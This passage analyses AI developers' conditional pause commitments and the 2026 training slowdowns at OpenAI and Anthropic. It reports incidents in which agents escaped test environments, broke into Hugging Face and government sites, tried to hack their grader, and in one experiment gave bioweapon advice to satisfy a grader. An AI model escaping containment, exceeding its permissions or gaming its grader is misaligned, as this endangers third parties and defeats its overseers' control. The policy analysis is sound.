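Most of the frameworks rely on *if-then commitments*, in which a developer promises that if a model shows capability X, work will stop until safeguard Y is in place. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In his main example, X is the ability to talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is ensuring that customers can't easily get that help from the model. A developer that finds X before it has Y delays the model's release, or its development if necessary.

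Two people who disagree about the danger can both accept a promise to stop if X appears. Suppose stopping would cost a company $10 billion. A director who sees a 5% chance that X will appear in the next two years expects the promise to cost $500 million, and can sign because that looks cheap. A director who sees a 60% chance expects it to cost $6 billion, but also has much more reason to want it.

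By the same arithmetic, the expected cost rises towards the full $10 billion as X gets closer, so a company that can rewrite its own promise has the most reason to do so just before it would have to stop.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those limits. The pledge made no exception for a company whose rivals continued development, but each company chose its own limits.

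### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The policy called the required sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. As late as May 2025, the summary in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

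The promise had some effect. Anthropic (2026) says it pushed staff to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version. But the higher levels, which would have been more expensive to meet, remained largely undefined.

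Anthropic also loosened some requirements. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, at the level first specified, would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards, only more testing. It also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after completing its latest round three days late and finding that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated the third level, it dropped the requirement that this level's security stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change, but it was also the one judging whether those reasons were good enough.

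By early 2026 the most important trigger, the automation of AI research, was becoming hard to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for this, but said that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy that contained the threshold.

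### What the 2026 policy requires

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 24 February 2026, requires the company to delay development if it has developed or will imminently develop a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay ends when Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or when it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Press accounts reported that Anthropic would delay only if it was leading the race and considered the risk material. The first condition is roughly right, but the second is not in the policy.

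This is stricter than the press version in one respect, because the company has to show that the risk is contained before it proceeds, even if nobody has shown that the risk is material. It is also narrower, because "highly capable" refers only to automating AI research. A model that could help build biological weapons but could not speed up research would not trigger the delay. Anthropic promises safeguards against that danger but does not promise to stop.

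A separate clause applies when competitors are close. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, it must match their overall level of safety and delay until it does. What the company owes therefore depends on its rivals:

| Rivals with or near a highly capable model | Anthropic's commitment |
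|---|---|
| None, on clear evidence | Delay until it can argue that the risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Some, all with strong safety measures on strong evidence | Delay until its own safety measures match theirs |
| Some, at least one of them careless | No commitment to delay |
| Too little evidence to tell | No commitment to delay, but the company will use its judgement |

The policy leaves Anthropic free to continue if a careless rival is close behind, which is the case most people worry about. Under another clause, if a competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

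Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It keeps the February wording of these commitments. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which allows a pause that the policy does not require. The training delay of November 2026 was of this kind, since Amodei presented it as a voluntary step towards legislation he wanted.

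Anthropic recommends a demanding standard for any developer proceeding with a model that can automate research, but says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone. The developer should show that even the most capable states could not steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe, and that no malicious employee, including the chief executive, could do so. It should also show that the model has no dangerous goals, while allowing for the possibility that AI models have manipulated the evidence.

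Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how to act on it. If they justify continuing largely on the grounds that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must both approve. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the company's share prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share and can overrule the trust with the employees' support (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Outside reviewers may publish criticism but cannot block the company's decisions.

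### A trigger that kept changing

Under Anthropic's February 2026 definition, a model was highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress itself or researchers' productivity, which is much easier. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning and said the threshold would be reached if either of two conditions was met. The first is that its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that progress doubles compared with what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and that help is a plausible cause.

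In July Anthropic tightened the second test, so that progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much to research. Suppose this earlier rate was a ninefold improvement a year, and that a chip shortage would now have slowed progress to threefold a year, but AI's help with research keeps it at ninefold. Two years at threefold make ninefold, so AI has doubled the rate of progress, which meets the April test. The July test would require an 81-fold improvement a year, equal to two years at the earlier rate.

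Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and progress at a steady overall speed gives little reason to expect acceleration. This is a sensible reading of the original purpose, but it leaves out a company that relies on AI models for most of its research while moving no faster than before. An undetected fault could still pass from one generation of that company's models to the next. The policy covers that danger under a separate heading, on misaligned models, which includes no promise to delay.

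The threshold was also ambiguous in practice. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest Claude model did not meet the threshold.

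Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading. But METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed its early-warning threshold by 15 July, almost four months before the 10 November announcement. A leading American company can expect its lead to last about that long, so it could lose the lead while deciding whether the trigger had been met.

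Anthropic's November finding probably satisfies much of the first condition for a delay, which also covers highly capable models the company will "imminently" develop. The condition about rivals is much harder to satisfy because no leading American developer is far ahead of the others. Even if the clause did apply, the delay would last only as long as Anthropic's lead, probably a few months at most.

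### The dispute over the rewrite

Anthropic gave three main reasons for abandoning the old promise. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had done less than the company hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it would need at higher levels were probably beyond any single company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

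Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher levels so they were easy to meet, and it deserves some credit for not doing so. Its broader argument is weaker. It says that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Whether that is true depends on how much of the danger comes from the company that pauses and how much time it has. In Gan's simulation, a lone pause by the leader helped a great deal if the danger ended with the first arrival. Anthropic also accepts, in its clause for a leading company, that a lone pause can make sense.

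In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the change, an Anthropic employee argues that the old policy was never as binding as people thought. The company could always revise it, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to the policy. Critics can fairly reply that this impression helped the company recruit staff and deal with governments.

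On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral promises to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, but because their views on AI differ so much, the total gives little indication of how many want Anthropic to restore those promises.

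In his essay of 30 November, Amodei defends Anthropic's record. He writes that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that it can best pull other companies towards safer practices from the front. The delay he announced is some evidence for this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the delay came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community and that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have admired the caution, or they may have expected a six-week delay to cost the company little.

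The delay also went further than the company's prospectus had suggested. In October, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but that any other pacing had to apply to the whole industry. The prospectus also described AI that improves AI as central to the business, and warned that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. A company's documents can therefore understate its willingness to stop, at least for a few weeks.

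The critics are right that the main loss is Anthropic's old commitment to stop because of what its own models could do, whatever its rivals did. Nobody outside the company could enforce that commitment, and its most important levels were undefined, but breaking it would have obviously embarrassed the company. Under the new policy, Anthropic can continue with a high-risk model without breaking any promise, as long as it publishes its reasons. Anthropic's October roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

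### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

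The clause in OpenAI's charter is meant to end a race, and development would continue at the other project. OpenAI would have to admit both that it was behind and that its rival could be trusted, which would be hard for a company competing for the same customers and researchers. Still, the charter fits well with Anthropic's clause for a leading company. If OpenAI fell behind and stood aside for Anthropic, Anthropic would have a longer lead and might then be obliged to use it to proceed more cautiously. But Google and the Chinese developers would still be competing and could prevent Anthropic from having that lead.

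OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is closer to an ordinary if-then commitment. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. Models at the High level need safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. For self-improvement, a model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

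OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold acceleration in AI research, while Anthropic's is a doubling. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but research could run at three times its old speed for a long time, which would put Anthropic over its threshold and leave OpenAI well below its own.

OpenAI's leadership makes these decisions, with advice from a group of staff and oversight from a board committee. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, judges that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stays more protective than that developer.

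OpenAI has also discussed slowing down in more general terms. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it asked whether the whole field should slow as AI approaches recursive self-improvement. In *Our principles* (2026), it wrote that it expects periods when it must work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". It did not say which problems would start such a period.

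On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This is the most absolute of the promises, since OpenAI would forgo superintelligence entirely and makes no exception for a rival that continues. But a company can believe that it is keeping control until very late, and OpenAI named no measurement that would show it was losing control and nobody outside the company to judge. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI can be built safely has the same weakness.

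### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a Chinese laboratory

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company tests models for early signs of dangerous capabilities, and if a model shows them before safeguards are ready, it may pause deployment or development, or run more precise tests instead. Internal councils make these decisions. In 2025 the company added that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did so. Anthropic adopted much the same reasoning a year later, but Google DeepMind attracted far less criticism for it, probably because it had never made so firm a promise.

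In its February 2025 framework, Meta says it will halt development of a model that would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophes, such as an attack with biological weapons, if it cannot reduce the risk enough. The word "uniquely" makes this commitment depend on what rivals have released. If another company's model already gives the same help, Meta's model no longer meets the condition for stopping, even though the danger is now more widespread.

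xAI, the maker of the Grok models, set numerical limits in August 2025. One of them requires a model to lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty called MASK before release, so a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. A number has the advantage that outsiders can repeat the test, but this one is so lenient that it reveals little about when xAI would stop. The company also says that it might shut down a system temporarily in response to an imminent threat, which would protect the public from a model already in use without halting work on its successor.

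In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops the InternLM models, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risk. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and one that crosses a red line requires a suspension of development, deployment or both. The laboratory tested recent models from several companies that month and found that some had crossed a yellow line but none had crossed a red one. On paper, the framework is as strict as the American ones, and it has no exception based on what rivals do. But it is weak evidence about what the commercial companies leading AI development in China would do, because the laboratory is not one of them.

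### Why the clauses may never fire

| Promise | Trigger | Role of rivals | Who judges | What stops | What lets work resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Next capability level reached before safeguards are ready | None in the main promise | Anthropic | Development and deployment | Adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic in the lead, 2026 | A model that automates or doubles AI progress | None may be close | Chief executive and safety officer | Development and deployment | Strong safety argument, or loss of the lead |
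| Anthropic with careful rivals, 2026 | The same | All that are close must be safe | The same | Development and deployment | Matching their safety |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | A rival likely to succeed within two years | Must be close and trustworthy | OpenAI | Competition with that rival | Not stated |
| OpenAI framework, 2025 | A Critical capability | Careless rivals can loosen the rules | Company leadership | Development | Safeguards for that level |
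| OpenAI, November 2026 | Surrender of human control | None | Not stated | Building superintelligence | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, 2024–25 | Warning signs before safeguards are ready | Adoption may depend on them | Internal councils | Deployment or development, optionally | Safeguards |
| Meta, 2025 | A model that uniquely enables a catastrophe | An equal model elsewhere removes the trigger | Company leadership | Development | Reduced risk |
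| xAI, 2025 | A failed test, or an imminent threat | None stated | xAI | Release or access | Passing the test, or the end of the threat |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | A red line | None stated | The developer | Development, deployment or both | Risk back below the line |

All of these promises rely on the company's own judgement, and the leading American developers add conditions about rivals. This is the assurance game again, because the conditions write each company's doubts about the others into its policy. Suppose that three companies each promise to stop once the other two have stopped. All three keep their promises whether they all stop or all continue. Since all three are working now, their promises don't require any of them to stop.

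Real clauses are harder to satisfy than this because they also require evidence. Suppose a company has four close rivals, all of them careful, and an 80% chance of confirming this for each one independently. Its chance of confirming it for all four is about 41%. If one of the four is a Chinese developer whose safeguards it has only a 10% chance of confirming, that drops to about 5%. A clause like Anthropic's, which requires strong evidence about *all* competitors near the threshold, can go unmet even when all of them are careful.

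The companies also have different triggers and may reach them months apart. If research speeds up threefold, Anthropic may consider itself past its threshold and look for evidence that OpenAI is taking equivalent precautions, while OpenAI sees no reason to halt under its own framework. By the time OpenAI reaches its trigger, Anthropic may have continued for months and changed its policy again.

Rivals' behaviour also loosens these policies more easily than it tightens them. A careless release by one company can loosen OpenAI's requirements and remove Meta's trigger. Only Anthropic promises to respond to better safety elsewhere, and it delays only if all its close competitors are careful.

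Conditional promises can still work. Eisenhower's conditional offer of 1958 led to a long halt in nuclear tests, but it came with a starting date, and both sides could detect most tests. The AI companies' clauses have no starting date, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had stopped training or was continuing in secret. Anthropic says in its policy that ideally third parties would decide which developers must prove their models safe and whether the proof is good enough. Companies would then not have to judge their rivals or be tempted to judge themselves leniently.

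## The slowdowns of 2026: what set them off and how much they slowed

Between April and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work several times for safety reasons. Only OpenAI's slowdown of its Astra model in August clearly followed from a written safety framework. The other stops came after accidents, or because executives decided that their safeguards were not good enough.

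### OpenAI stops twice

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model, and that they attacked Hugging Face because it might hold material that would help them complete the test. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in afterwards, thought the agents were trying to get a high score and were not pursuing a longer-term plan.

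OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued, partly so that OpenAI could gather evidence about the models' behaviour before starting the large one.

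By then OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI wrote that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

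To its credit, OpenAI acted before confirming that Astra was at the Critical level. But it stopped only the work that failed its stricter security rules, whereas the framework calls for a halt in development at that level. OpenAI later confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and judged the model safe enough to go ahead. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI had begun releasing Astra a few days earlier. This is the clearest case so far of an if-then commitment taking effect, and it slowed one model for about four weeks.

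OpenAI paused training again on 25 September. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that, hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites went beyond their instructions. But OpenAI's own incident report links the pause to a model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). This escape was separate from the earlier break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today, reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, which reached a human reviewer three minutes later. OpenAI considered the escape less serious than the earlier incidents.

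OpenAI's September pause covered training, evaluation and internal tool use for its newest models, while ChatGPT and the service for outside developers ran as usual. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to "hit pause" again. It abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one with more work on alignment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, four weeks after the pause began, described resuming frontier training.

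Three days into the pause, OpenAI also held back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

### Anthropic's pauses, and an earlier effort

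Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests at outside organisations. The earliest had happened in April and gone unnoticed for about three months, as Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter to the company. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's pause therefore owed a good deal to OpenAI's disclosure, without which Anthropic might not have searched its records.

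Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, reports that the company paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside parties and briefly paused its own. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a monitor to catch models trying to escape. (An environment is a set of tasks and the software in which a model attempts them and is scored.) Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still had to wait for a manual review or a better monitor.

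Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a security effort that began in early April, when the company decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Some reports wrongly described the engineers' transfer as a response to the incidents above. Beijing Business Today, for example, called it a corrective measure.

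That spring Anthropic also froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. During the freeze it found faults in more than 10% of the environments, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

Such faults can make a model dangerous. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, then tested it in simulations. The model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and to satisfy a grader it gave advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave as much in the cyberattack simulations. The company was testing its own remedy, so the result needs outside confirmation, but it suggests that a month of repairs can make models safer even if it hardly slows AI development.

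### Why Amodei changed his mind

Before the summer, Anthropic had argued that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. In September, Amodei said he now wanted the whole industry to slow down, partly because of the acceleration since the summer, which he attributed mainly to recursive self-improvement.

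The other was the Hugging Face incident. The agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei thought a more capable group with similar motives could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, he argued that every frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

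Both reasons concern the danger, so Amodei had come to see the risk as greater. Anthropic may also have had less to lose by slowing down. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley guessed that American companies had become less worried about Chinese developers catching up, because those developers were falling behind as distillation became harder. He added that safety problems had already delayed OpenAI that autumn by about as much time as Anthropic was giving up. This is a guess about motives, but a company does lose less by slowing down when its closest rival has just been delayed by several weeks.

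### The measures of November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had and wanted time to improve both, especially the protection of its model weights. Lotz reported that it would postpone the run further if necessary. Research and development continued.

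According to Amodei, Anthropic decided on the delay without an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred. The summer's incidents probably still influenced the decision, since they were one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. But this time Anthropic stopped before anything had gone wrong in the model concerned. Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, had asked for this after the earlier pauses, writing "Next time let's do it proactively".

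As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted the 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model for capability research. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. The pause has no fixed length, and ending it depends on better filters against misuse.

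| Slowdown | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | Length | Condition for resuming | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning on models due for release | Smaller runs, products | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Secured environments, wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Astra, August | Possible Critical cyber capability | Work below the new security standard | Work that met it | About four weeks | Safeguards for that level | Axios |
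| OpenAI, September | Escape from a training environment | Training, evaluation and internal tool use | ChatGPT, developer service | Around four weeks | Confidence in new safeguards | Condon |
| Anthropic, April | Growing exposure to attack | Most new product features, some research | Other research | Until early summer for most teams | Exit criteria for each team | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, August | Incidents during outside tests | Riskier training environments, cyber tests | Products | Several weeks | New monitor or manual review | Anthropic |
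| Anthropic's next model, November | A higher standard, no incident | Pretraining | Research, products | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | StanislavKrym |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Each new frontier model | Its use in capability research | Other uses | 14 days | End of the period | Lotz |
| Anthropic's releases, November | Safeguards lagging behind | General release of new advanced models | Models already released | Open-ended | Better filters against misuse | Eadicicco |

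### Days, weeks or months

A company can stop for six weeks but delay the arrival of dangerous AI by far less. Lifland reports the AI Futures Project model's estimates of the effect of Anthropic's measures on two milestones: AI that matches the best human researchers and can fully automate AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
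|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay to pretraining, by contrast, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

The delay slows progress so little because staff and existing models keep finding better methods during the six weeks, and the company can use those methods when the run starts. The new model arrives late, but it is probably better than it would have been on time. The company mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research.

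The setback from a late model depends on how much the model would speed up research. If it would make research faster by a fraction x, getting it 42 days late sets research back by 42x/(1 + x) days. When x is 6%, that is about 2.4 days, close to the AI Futures Project's result. If the model would double the speed of research, the same delay would set research back by 21 days. This calculation is much simpler than the project's own, but it suggests that a delay to training will slow progress more once models do most of the research.

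A waiting period works differently because it applies to every new model. If a company has to wait 14 days before using each new model for research, its research always depends on models at least two weeks old. This slows the research, so the next model arrives later. These delays add up, so the second milestone is delayed by more than the first.

These estimates have wide ranges, and Lifland warns of "high uncertainty". He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. For the 60 to 90 day period, the project generously assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, but Anthropic's 14-day promise covers only models that advance the frontier. A company could therefore avoid the wait by making several small improvements, and lose less time than the model predicts. A waiting period that binds only the leader can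 also be dangerous. In Gan's simulation, a similar rule raised global risk when the follower kept racing.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. That is compatible with a loss of 2 to 3 days, because he is measuring the delay against a commercial lead. If Anthropic is three months ahead, releasing its next model six weeks late could halve its lead with customers, even though its research has hardly slowed. Delaying pretraining therefore gains society little time for the commercial lead the company gives up. It makes more sense as a way to protect one model, since the weights are harder to steal if the company improves its security before training the model.

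OpenAI's September pause probably slowed research more per day, because it also stopped the newest models from using tools inside the company. The extra monitoring will slow research for longer. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Work that used to need 100 units of computing power now needs 120, so with a fixed number of chips, the company gets about 17% less of that work done for as long as the monitoring lasts.

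### What a costly signal would look like

Rivals and governments want to know whether these companies would also slow down when they had far more to lose. The political scientist James Fearon studied a similar problem in international crises, where a bluffing government can make the same threats as one that is prepared to fight. In 1997 he distinguished two kinds of *costly signal*, an action that is more believable than words because the government gives up or risks something by taking it. A government *sinks costs* when it spends something it cannot get back, for example by building up its forces. It *ties its hands* when it arranges to be worse off only if it later backs down, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking.

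Such a signal is convincing only if a bluffer would not gain by sending it. Suppose a company that does not care about safety gains G if people believe it does. It will accept a sunk cost K to be believed if K is smaller than G, and it will make a promise it expects to break if the penalty for breaking it is smaller than G.

For a company with publicly traded shares, G can be very large. In August Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue (Kahn, 2026), or $7.5 billion in six weeks. If releasing its next model six weeks late cost it a tenth of its sales over that period, it would lose $750 million. Both companies reportedly hoped to be valued at roughly a trillion dollars in their share offerings, and at that value a 0.1% rise in the share price would be worth $1 billion to shareholders. The delay may have cost Anthropic much more or less than $750 million, but the cost alone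 cannot show that the company was sincere.

OpenAI's pauses also set back its research. It wrote that the new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in September it gave up a training run. But a company that cared only about money would probably also have stopped after its agents attacked another business, to avoid lawsuits and another scandal. The slowing of Astra is better evidence of a commitment that worked, because OpenAI had published the rule in advance and ignoring it after admitting that Astra might be at the Critical level would have been an obvious breach. The commitment was still fairly loose, because OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

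Anthropic began its security effort in April, before any of the summer's disclosures, and gave up months of product development for it, so publicity is unlikely to have been the motive. But model weights are among the company's most valuable property, and it would have good reason to protect them even if it did not fear a catastrophe.

The pretraining delay is more informative in one way, because no accident forced it, but it is hard to check. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on their later training anyway. The Reagan administration had a similar suspicion about the Soviet test halt of 1985. A third commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone at Anthropic would probably expose a fake delay after such a public announcement. The risk of exposure constrains the company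 only to the extent that its employees are willing to speak out.

The 14-day waiting period is a weaker signal. Anthropic loses nothing by it until its next frontier model is ready, and can end it without breaking a promise because it calls the waiting period an experiment. The pause in releases is much easier to check, because anyone can see whether a new model is on sale, and it may cost Anthropic revenue every week. But the pause does little about recursive self-improvement, which would take place inside the company.

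Most of the pauses in training lasted two to six weeks, less than the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. They are good evidence that a developer will give up part of its lead for safety. Neither company has yet slowed long enough that it should have expected a rival to overtake it.

### Share offerings and regulation

Critics suspect the announcements were meant to help sell shares or shape regulation. Nolan wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be competing to look the most safety-conscious without slowing so much that they lost customers. Both were reportedly preparing share offerings at the time.

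The timing supports this charge less well for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Amodei announced the pretraining delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, too late to raise the offering price, though it could still benefit existing shareholders. OpenAI announced its pauses while it was reportedly preparing an offering, but it had to admit at the same time that it had lost control of its agents, which was unlikely to attract investors. Announcing the pauses could still have been an attempt to limit the damage from that admission.

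The critics are partly right about regulation, since Amodei himself presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards the legislation he proposes. He acknowledges that people have accused the company of hype and of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wants rules that serve its own interests. The investor David Sacks has objected that Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Testing requirements could burden small companies more than large ones. But a waiting period for frontier models would most burden the companies that train them and would not affect small developers far behind the frontier, so it would be a strange choice if Anthropic mainly wanted to hold back smaller competitors.

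In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes dictate its choice in ways that are not obvious. This seems fair, and it applies to OpenAI too. Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Both companies then made real sacrifices, though these were small enough for a company with mixed motives to accept.

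Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the summer's pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Anthropic's stock market listing may help a little with verification. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important, so Anthropic now has more to lose by faking a delay. However, investors may also resist a real delay if it lasts much longer than six weeks.

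## Measurements that could set off a slowdown

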